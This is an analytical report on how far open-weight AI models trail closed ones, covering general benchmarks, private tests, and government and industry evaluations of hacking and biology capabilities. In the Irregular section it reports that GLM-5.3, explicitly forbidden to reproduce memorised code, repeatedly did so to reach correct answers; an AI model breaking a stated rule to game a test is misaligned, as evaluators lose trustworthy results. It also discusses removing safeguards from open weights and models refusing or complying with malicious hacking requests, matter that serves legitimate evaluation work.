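The gap was roughly eight to ten months on the private benchmarks, and the analysts concluded that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. On both the public and private benchmarks, the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since. The two sets share no tests, which makes the common trend more credible, though the analysts do not claim that this proves it.

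Each data point measures how long an open model took to match a closed one. The analysts overstate the result when they also say that the best open models now perform like the best closed models of eight to ten months ago. Kimi K2.5 closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, but one of the analysts acknowledged that the model itself was less than ten months behind. The private figure is therefore comparable to the 256 days that Kimi K2.6 took to match GPT-5 on the ECI, but not to Epoch AI's four months, which is an average current lag.

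The estimate of eight to ten months could be too long. The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run, and testers usually run more closed models than open ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky. Missing scores could also lengthen the estimate. DeepSeek V4 Pro had no official score on ARC-AGI-2, but a reader pointed out that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had measured it at 46 per cent. One of the analysts agreed that an official score around that level would have added gaps of about five months between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the closed models of November 2025. The analysts had left out the government's result because its test conditions differed.

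The private tests also differ from the public ones in subject. All three benchmarks in the analysts' "reasoning" category are private, and that category has the largest gap. The data cannot show whether the gap is larger because the tests are private or because open models are worse at puzzles. The scores also vary in quality. For instance, independent testers ran every model for GPQA Diamond, WeirdML and METR's horizons, while the models' developers supplied about 70 per cent of the GSM8K scores.

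### WeirdML and the time it took to match o1

The same group runs WeirdML, a test in which a model writes code to solve 19 unusual machine-learning problems. The model gets five attempts per run, and its score is the average of its best accuracy on each problem. The group had already used WeirdML in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, written about 11 months after o1-preview came out, to compare models going back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

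On WeirdML, Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4 more than a year after GPT-4 came out, a lag similar to that on the public indices. DeepSeek-R1 arrived four months after the reasoning model o1-preview but did not match it. DeepSeek's improved R1 of May 2025 did not match it either, and Qwen3, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 were only roughly level with DeepSeek. Open models had therefore still not reached o1's level after at least 11 months. The conclusion at the time was that the gap was not shrinking, with the caveat that this rested on very little data.

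SemiAnalysis estimates that the May 2025 version of R1 closed the same gap in 8.5 months on its composite of public tests. The original R1 had crossed o1-preview's thresholds on many other benchmarks in 4.3 months. Estimates of DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI therefore range from 4.3 months to more than 11, and the longest comes from the private test.

### METR's time horizon for Kimi K2 Thinking

In November 2025 Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model that scored 67 on the Intelligence Index. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* (2025) placed it just behind GPT-5, which was three months old. At the time, the index included the public tests MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025.

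METR, whose tasks are private, put the same model's 50 per cent time horizon at 58 minutes, about the same as that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. On this test, then, Kimi was more than eight months behind. This agrees with the eight-month upper bound that the UK AI Security Institute drew from METR's time horizons a month later.

Mozilla's 4.4-month estimate also comes from METR's data, so a private test does not always show a long lag. But Mozilla reached it by fitting curves, and around the time of the May analysis Kimi K2 Thinking was still the last Chinese model METR had measured. With so few open models, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve. Tom's Hardware also reports that Mozilla campaigns for open models and that its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy. The estimate may still be right, but the direct comparison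 for Kimi K2 Thinking needs fewer assumptions.

### Version 5 of the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it was adding private test sets to version 4.2 of its index "to prevent gaming". By its own count, private questions or answers carried 40 per cent of the weight in that version and 45 per cent in version 4.3. Version 5, released on 28 October 2026, raised the share to 60 per cent, according to *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

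The new index has nine tests in four equally weighted categories. Artificial Analysis describes the private ones in its methodology. AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. AutomationBench-AA has 657 office workflows that run across several apps, and a model scores zero on a task if it breaks a rule. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions, and its scoring considers both correct and invented answers. CritPt includes hard scientific problems that only an official server can grade. FrontierCode 2.0, from the AI company Cognition, has 132 tasks that involve changing real open-source projects. Scores depend on whether a project's maintainers would accept the change, so code that runs can still score zero.

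Under version 4.3, the best open model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5, the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. That gap counts Kimi as open, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights when version 5 came out. The best models that anyone could download then were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32. They were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and 4 behind Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model. Moonshot published Kimi's weights a week later, on 4 November, after opening its interface to the model on 23 October, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

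The scores on the individual tests only partly support IT之家's view that secrecy explains the wider gap. IT之家 writes that the new tests removed scores built on public question banks. Moonshot published a table of results for six of the nine tests when it released Kimi's weights, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces it. Multiplying each difference in score by the test's weight in the overall score shows roughly where the 12 points come from.

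| Test | Weight | Private | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Points of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase (a rating, rescaled for the index) | 15% | Yes | 1678 | 1803 | 0.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Yes | 73.3 | 69.5 | −0.2 |
| GDP.pdf (questions on long documents) | 5% | No | 34.6 | 30.6 | −0.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | No | 65.7 | 66.4 | 0.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | No | 38.1 | 63.3 | 3.8 |
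| HLE-Diamond | 10% | No | 39.4 | 60.9 | 2.2 |

The four public tests carry 40 per cent of the weight and account for nearly 6 points of the 12-point gap, almost all from a set of scientific computing tasks and a set of expert questions. Kimi was close to Opus 5.5 or ahead of it on the private office work, so its other losses must be mostly in the three private tests missing from the table. But closed models don't clearly win on FrontierCode, one of those three, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 25.7. The gap widened in version 5 partly because questions were hidden and partly because hard science got more weight, and open models are weak there whether or not the questions are secret.

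Two versions of the same exam give better evidence of overfitting. Humanity's Last Exam has been public for a long time, and HLE-Diamond is a newer version with 1,000 questions. In Moonshot's own results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 51.1 per cent on the full exam and 39.4 on Diamond, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash drops from 42.6 to 21.6. Opus 5.5 rises slightly, from 59.8 to 60.9, and GPT-6 Astra rises from 53.6 to 65.8. Kimi's deficit against Opus 5.5 grows from 9 points to more than 21. Models that had partly memorised the old exam would score lower on Diamond, but so would models that are weaker on the particular questions it contains. Diamond cannot be harder for every model, because Astra does better on it.

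The clearest result for open models is on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a model carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67 per cent in Artificial Analysis's runs, the highest of any model. Its lead over Opus 5.5 is too small to mean much, because the benchmark has only 66 tasks and each is worth about 1.5 points. Its lead of more than seven points over Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Moonshot's table is more meaningful. However, the test is public and popular, so developers have reason to train models on similar tasks. Hackers also do much of their work on the command line, so if the skill is real, it matters more for misuse than a weakness on exam questions.

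These point gaps don't convert directly into months. The 64-day lag that Raschka gives for the same Kimi model comes from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis launched alongside version 5. The Progress Index covers models back to 2022, so it presumably relies on older tests, which are mostly public.

### Tests that developers had little reason to prepare for

An obscure test can resist overfitting because developers are unlikely to have trained for it specifically. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported on a visual reasoning benchmark of 60 photographs from three builds of IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open models trailed by about seven months, which is between the public and private figures in the May analysis. The test is small. If each photograph counts as one question, a score of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points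 either way. The frontier was rising by about five points a month, so the lag could easily be five or nine months.

Agent Arena rates models on people's real working sessions with AI agents rather than on fixed questions. It records signals such as whether users confirm that a task is done, complain or have to correct the model, and how often the model's commands fail. It then estimates how much better or worse each model does than the average. After more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-ranked open model, at thirteenth overall. Its net improvement over the average was 5.1 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent for its predecessor, Kimi K3, in July's version. The ranking cannot be converted into a lag in months, but thirteenth is low for a model that leads Terminal-Bench.

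The May analysts suspect that the gap in real work is larger than the gap on benchmarks, even private ones. They reason that developers train on the kinds of task that are easy to mark, which are also the kinds that end up in public and private benchmarks, and that closed companies have more business customers and more feedback from actual use. They call this speculation. One example that fits comes from SemiAnalysis, whose staff still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may beat it on the firm's own composite. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model.

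### Comparing models on the benchmarks of their own era

SemiAnalysis argues against using a single set of tests for all years, because developers improve on each benchmark until nearly all models score well and it no longer distinguishes between them. It therefore splits the history into three eras and asks how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era.

In the early scaling era, open models took just under 17 months to catch up, from GPT-3.5 Turbo in March 2023 to Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 (the earlier figure of about 20 months counts from ChatGPT's launch). The reasoning era began with o1-preview. R1 started 12.1 points behind on the composite, compared with 35.8 for Llama 2, and the updated R1 closed the gap 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. For the agentic era, SemiAnalysis used four newer tests, partly to limit memorisation. They cover software engineering,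 command-line work, web research and banking customer service. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6. SemiAnalysis concludes that the catch-up time halves with each era.

This is the opposite of the trend in the May analysis, and the two differ mainly in how they treat DeepSeek-R1. The May analysis counts thresholds, and by that measure R1 matched much of o1-preview in 4.3 months, so the gap was narrowest in January 2025 and could only widen afterward. SemiAnalysis requires a match on the whole composite, which R1 missed, so the reasoning era gets 8.5 months and the next era looks like an improvement. The halving is also based on three eras, with one or two pairs of models in each, and a drop from 8.5 to 6 months is not a halving. SemiAnalysis starts the agentic era with Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5.2, which scored higher, because it judged Opus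 4.5 to feel more reliable.

Closed companies may now spend longer on safety testing, which would shorten the measured times. SemiAnalysis responds that long testing periods are not new, since OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training. It estimates the same gap at 114 days for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic trained before Fable. The method is still vulnerable to overfitting, because its composites consist largely of public tests, and Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 came out after those tests had become standard targets for developers.

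### Whether private tests exaggerate the lag

Private tests can understate the abilities of open models. To keep their questions secret, METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML team avoid Chinese developers' own interfaces and run open models through other hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. Those companies may serve a worse version of the model by storing its weights at lower precision to save memory (quantisation), cutting answers short or misreading its requests to use a tool.

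The effect can be large. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) described surprising differences between hosts on a mathematics test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Artificial Analysis (2026) ran official weights on its own machines and compared them with the hosted versions. On a test of tool use, gpt-oss-120b scored 22 per cent on some hosts, against 37 per cent for the reference copy. With the slope of 0.1 used above, that is a loss of about seven ECI points, or six months of progress. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 scored half the reference or less on expert questions, because they stopped the model before it had finished reasoning. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference. A tester who compares several hosts can avoid the worst of them, though small losses are hard to detect.

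Poor hosting explains very little of the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the best closed models. Moonshot, which has a strong incentive to serve its own model well, measured 39.4 per cent on HLE-Diamond and 38.1 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science. Artificial Analysis measured 37 and 34 per cent. The best closed scores on these tests are between 63 and 68 per cent, whether Moonshot or Artificial Analysis measured them.

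Closed models may also have an unfair advantage on private tests, because testing one requires sending the questions to its developer's servers. A careful tester can keep the questions from open developers, but has to rely on closed developers not to look at them. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, calls its question set semi-private for this sort of reason, and OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath problems. If a developer trained on such questions, its model would cross thresholds early and the measured lag would be too long. The May analysts cite both ARC-AGI and FrontierMath as reasons their private figure may be too high. They offer no evidence that any developer trained on the questions, and keeping the answers secret makes such training less useful.

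Testers may also underestimate what open models can do. Getting the best performance from a model, known as elicitation, depends on the prompt, the tools and how long the model can think. On Version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 23 points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, at ten times the cost per task. That gain is almost twice the 12-point gap to Kimi. A tester who tunes the set-up for closed models and then uses it unchanged on open ones could add several points to the measured gap. Standard rules, such as Artificial Analysis's practice of allowing every reasoning model its maximum output, reduce this effect but do not remove it.

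An attacker with the weights can choose the hardware, avoid careless hosts and spend weeks on prompts and tools. They can also train the model further on the task they care about, which benchmark testers normally don't do. To the extent that poor hosting and weak elicitation lengthen the lag measured in private tests, those estimates overstate how far behind a determined attacker would be.

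## Tests of hacking and biological capabilities

Keeping a harmful capability from attackers depends on how far open models lag in that capability, which a general index measures only roughly. Hacking draws on coding, where Dborin found that the lag had fallen to one or two months. It also takes many steps in a row, and the UK AI Security Institute used METR's long tasks to estimate an upper bound of eight months on the lag, twice its figure for general benchmarks. Based on these results, the lag in hacking could be shorter or longer than the general lag.

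Closed developers can also pull ahead in a single field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into a Cyber ECI, a version of the index for hacking alone. On it, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored about seven months ahead of the trend. Hacking is only part of a general index, so a jump like that affects the general lag less, but in hacking it leaves open models with about seven extra months of progress to make up.

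Some tests of hacking ability are short puzzles with a hidden answer, often called capture-the-flag challenges. Others give the model a known flaw in a program and ask for an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program should not allow. The most realistic tests are cyber ranges, simulated company networks where the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish. Open models trail closed ones by different amounts on each kind of test, which explains much of the disagreement between estimates of the lag.

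### AISI's comparison of July 2026

AISI published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones in hacking in July 2026. It tested the two open models that seemed most likely to lead at the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April and GLM-5.2 from June.

The first part used 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding flaws in software, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking websites or breaking encryption. AISI grades the tasks by the human experience they require. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice with one to three years in the field, 19 suit a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

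GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each open model still matched the same closed models when AISI repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task.

The second part used a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps in order, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was just under seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model at hacking even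 when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore at least seven months behind on this test, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 rather than V4 Pro.

AISI gives the network results less weight than the narrow tasks because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. A skilled criminal can take over when the model gets stuck, so the four-month lag on separate tasks is the better guide to how much help that person gets. Someone who can only start the model and wait needs it to finish the whole attack, where the lag was nearly seven months.

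AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The lag seems to have shrunk, although the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on two models.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could finish 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, significantly outperformed this trend and succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in AISI's set. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat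 the jump.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI ran the open models through other hosts, so actual costs may vary.

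The $85 cost of using Opus would matter little to an attacker with one target. Attacking a thousand targets would cost $85,000 with Opus and about $1,200 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though V4 Pro would get less far into each network.

AISI lists several limits to its study. It did not tune its set-up for the open models, so its results probably understate their abilities slightly. Its ranges have no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on them does not mean that a model could break into a well-defended company. The study covers only hacking, and AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other dangerous skills.

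### CAISI's assessments of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), examined the same open model that month. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines benchmark results as the ECI does but omits the slope, so it treats every task as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. CAISI estimated overall capability using 15 benchmarks and 35 models, and estimated hacking ability separately. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall capability and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. That puts it about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

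The table gives some of CAISI's scores, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (building exploits) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond (capture-the-flag) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| FrontierScience (science olympiad problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
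| GPQA Diamond (graduate science questions) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

CAISI ran the open models on its own servers, which avoids the problem of careless hosts that affects many private tests. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set up Z.ai's model correctly. CAISI disabled the filters that Anthropic and OpenAI put around their models, so the closed models' scores measure what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

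Both of its current hacking benchmarks are public, so developers could have trained for them. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than Opus 4.6, although Z.ai had placed its coding between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. If GLM-5.2's hacking scores are inflated in the same way, the true lag is longer than four months. However, AISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same closed model using its own narrow tasks, which makes a large error less likely.

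CAISI had tested earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025, comparing R1, its May 2025 update and V3.1 with leading American models on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models did significantly worse and were less cost-effective, according to Longterm Wiki's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The cost finding no longer holds, at least for hacking. In AISI's 2026 figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about a forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5 on tasks that both could do.

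### Kimi K3

The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 after its interface opened on 16 July 2026. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights, and updated it on 12 August.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, and the best of them succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone gives it initial access.

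That one success came less than four months after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the first closed models to finish the network, which are from April. The lag therefore looks short, but open models have not matched the closed models' reliability. One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, ten attempts give about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. A failed attempt on the simulated network only uses up tokens, but one on a real network may alert the defenders, so reliability matters more as defences improve.

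Kimi K3 was further behind on ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Models earn credit for each stage they complete on the way to full control. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, slightly above the 21.4 per cent CAISI had given it earlier in July. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the target. The best closed models achieved it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The institutes did not convert any of these results into a lag in months.

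### Four months or seven for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, NIST called GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking yet and estimated that it trailed leading American systems by about four months. Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) found that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's Cyber ECI matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

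The table lists published estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. One is 5.7 months, from Lyptus Research, which measured time horizons on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

| Source | Open model | Test | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 |
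| Lyptus Research, in The Decoder | Open models in general | Time horizons on 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow tasks; 32-step network | 5; at least 7 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks; 32-step network | 4; just under 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3 | Hacking tasks | About 4 |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |

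NIST and Epoch AI may disagree less about GLM-5.3 than their figures suggest. Suppose its true level is between Opus 4.6, from February, and Mythos Preview, from April. At the end of August, when Z.ai was due to publish the weights, its lag would be four to five months if measured from Mythos Preview, the first closed model to beat it, and six to seven months if measured from Opus 4.6, the last record-holder it beat. The choice between these two methods would be enough to produce both published figures. For Kimi K2.6, it made a difference of six weeks.

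Much of the difference could also come from the organisations counting back from different dates. If open models were four months behind at the end of August, they were more than five and a half months behind by 16 October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, unless a better one had appeared in between.

The choice of tasks probably affects the measured lag too. The Cyber ECI consists mostly of tests of exploit building. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had made a major advance in this skill, and it is also where Kimi K3 did worst against closed models. The index should therefore show a longer lag than one that also counts cryptography puzzles and simple web attacks. This makes Lee and Barry's estimate the better guide to how long attackers might wait for a model that can write advanced exploits. For routine hacking skills, AISI's estimate of four months on narrow tasks is more useful.

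Even so, GLM-5.3 can build some serious exploits. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that it produced working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, so it did not have to discover the flaws itself. In its own test, Anthropic found GLM-5.3 almost level with Mythos, which is at the other end of the range from Lee and Barry's estimate. The next section examines that test.

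### Irregular's 13 attack scenarios

The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder test, described in Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Irregular built 13 scenarios from real incidents, each requiring an attack with several dependent stages. The model had to choose a route, coordinate the stages and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 refused none of the scenarios and completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model.

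GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. The Straits Times notes that the two tests differed, so the comparison shows a large gap but not its exact size. It also doesn't show the lag in months, because Astra came out after GLM-5.3. Irregular gives a better clue to the lag by comparing GLM-5.3's progress with what it had seen in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If no closed model managed such scenarios before then, GLM-5.3 was at most eight or nine months behind on them.

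Irregular also tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source code. Code the model had memorised in training played a part in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. Sometimes it gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only confirmed something the model had already found. These tests did not forbid this. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly forbade the model to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer.

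A model that remembers the original code can notice what the testers changed without understanding why the change is dangerous. It would not have that advantage with a flaw that was always in the code, so scores on this kind of test overstate how well a model would find unknown flaws in real software. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it is unclear whether memorisation makes the lag look shorter or only inflates all the scores. The 80 per cent figure does not apply to the 13 attack scenarios, which were a different test.

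### The tests in which open models are nearly level

In November 2026 Wired reported that open models had almost caught up with the restricted ones at breaking into networks. The evidence came from Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, which built two simulated corporate networks. In one, the model had to get into a company through its public website. In the other, it had to break into one company to reach a second.

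Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of Wired's article, reports that GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved customers, met about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

The gap between the models differed between the two networks. On the harder one, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87 per cent) and DeepSeek's open model met 21 (68 per cent), a gap of 19 percentage points. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes the overall scores as averages across the two tests. If both tests count equally, DeepSeek was level or slightly ahead on the easier network, with about 78 per cent of objectives met against about 75 per cent for OpenAI's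 model.

Nikhil Ravi, a researcher at Vals, concluded that open models are beginning to catch up with the best closed models, which only trusted customers can use. His conclusion is reasonable for the easier network, but two networks are a small sample.

In a test by the Israeli security firm A Security, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 matched or beat five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The firm generated new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash also found 86 per cent.

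The test covered 14 flaws, so the difference between 93 and 86 per cent is a single flaw. It also left out the strongest closed models. It included no Anthropic model, and the OpenAI model whose cost the article gives, GPT-5.6 Sol, is older than GPT-6 Astra. The firm ran each model inside its own system of four cooperating agents, which may have helped weaker models more than strong ones. The result is good evidence that open models can find ordinary website flaws about as well as commercial models can, but weak evidence of how far they trail the frontier.

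Results on AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, show how much further the closed frontier has gone. The range simulates a research company with up-to-date defences and, unlike The Last Ones, contains no attack route planted by its designers. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168.

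AISI cautioned that it had disabled the models' safeguards, that the network had no human defenders, that one of Windows' main protections was off, and that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than intended. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the test does distinguish between two generations of closed models.

The important date for keeping this capability from attackers is September 2026, when OpenAI first released a model that could do this. If open models trail by AISI's range of four to seven months here too, one could reach the same level between January and April 2027. Those dates are on the early side, because AISI's range is closer to a lag at release than to a catch-up time, and the catch-up time is never shorter than the lag at release.

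### Refusals

These tests measure what a model can do, but someone misusing a model also has to get it to cooperate. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which had no stated criminal purpose. The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark on it.

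An open model's refusals do little to keep unrestricted AI from attackers, because anyone who has the weights can remove its safeguards. CAISI makes the same point about its own results, which show only how easy the models are to misuse through ordinary requests.

AISI and CAISI measure the lag by comparing open models with closed models whose outer safeguards they have disabled. That is the right comparison for estimating when a capability will reach attackers, but most attackers never get that version of a closed model. An attacker choosing today between GLM-5.3 and a closed model that refuses to help may find the open one more useful, even though it is less capable.

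### Biology

There is much less evidence on biology. The concern is that a model could help someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen, and the lag that matters is how long open models take to offer the same help as closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute's July study did not cover biology. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that models now outperform PhD-level experts on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, but its estimate of the lag is not specific to biology.

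SaferAI comes closest to estimating the lag. It put GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks, which is too vague to plan around. GPT-5.5 was less than two months old when Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so the estimate could mean that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.5 a little later, or that it matched a closed model from several months earlier. SaferAI's trouble with Opus 4.7 on the hacking benchmark also shows that refusals can interfere with such comparisons.

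CAISI's biology test measured how willing models are to answer sensitive biological questions, not how much they know. CAISI recorded how often each model answered and how much relevant detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and in more detail, though less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested.

The science benchmarks in CAISI's table give some indirect evidence about biological capabilities. On GPQA Diamond, which includes biology questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent, slightly above Opus 4.8 and 4 points below GPT-5.5. On FrontierScience it scored between 4 and 9 points below the three closed models, with a standard error of about 3 points on each score. Open models appear close to closed ones on written tests of scientific knowledge.

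But both benchmarks are public, both mix biology with physics and chemistry, and models score so high on GPQA Diamond that it barely separates them. The questions also cover established science. Someone trying to produce a pathogen would need help when laboratory work goes wrong, and exam scores are a poor measure of a model's ability to provide it.

Biological capabilities are also harder to test than hacking. A computer can check within minutes whether an exploit works, but properly checking laboratory advice requires people to carry it out. Testers therefore rely on written questions, and they have good reason not to publish the most dangerous ones. This makes it hard for outsiders to repeat the tests on each new open model, as Epoch AI and others do with general benchmarks.

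The lag in hacking is not a reliable guide to the lag in biology. The lag in biology could be longer because Z.ai and its competitors have commercial reasons to improve at coding, which also improves hacking, but those reasons do not apply to laboratory work with pathogens. But it could also be shorter, because much of the relevant knowledge is in published papers that every developer can train on. Measuring it would require running the same demanding biology test on open and closed models from several dates, with their safeguards disabled. Neither SaferAI's comparison nor CAISI's comes close to that.

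## A restricted release and its open-weight successor: Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

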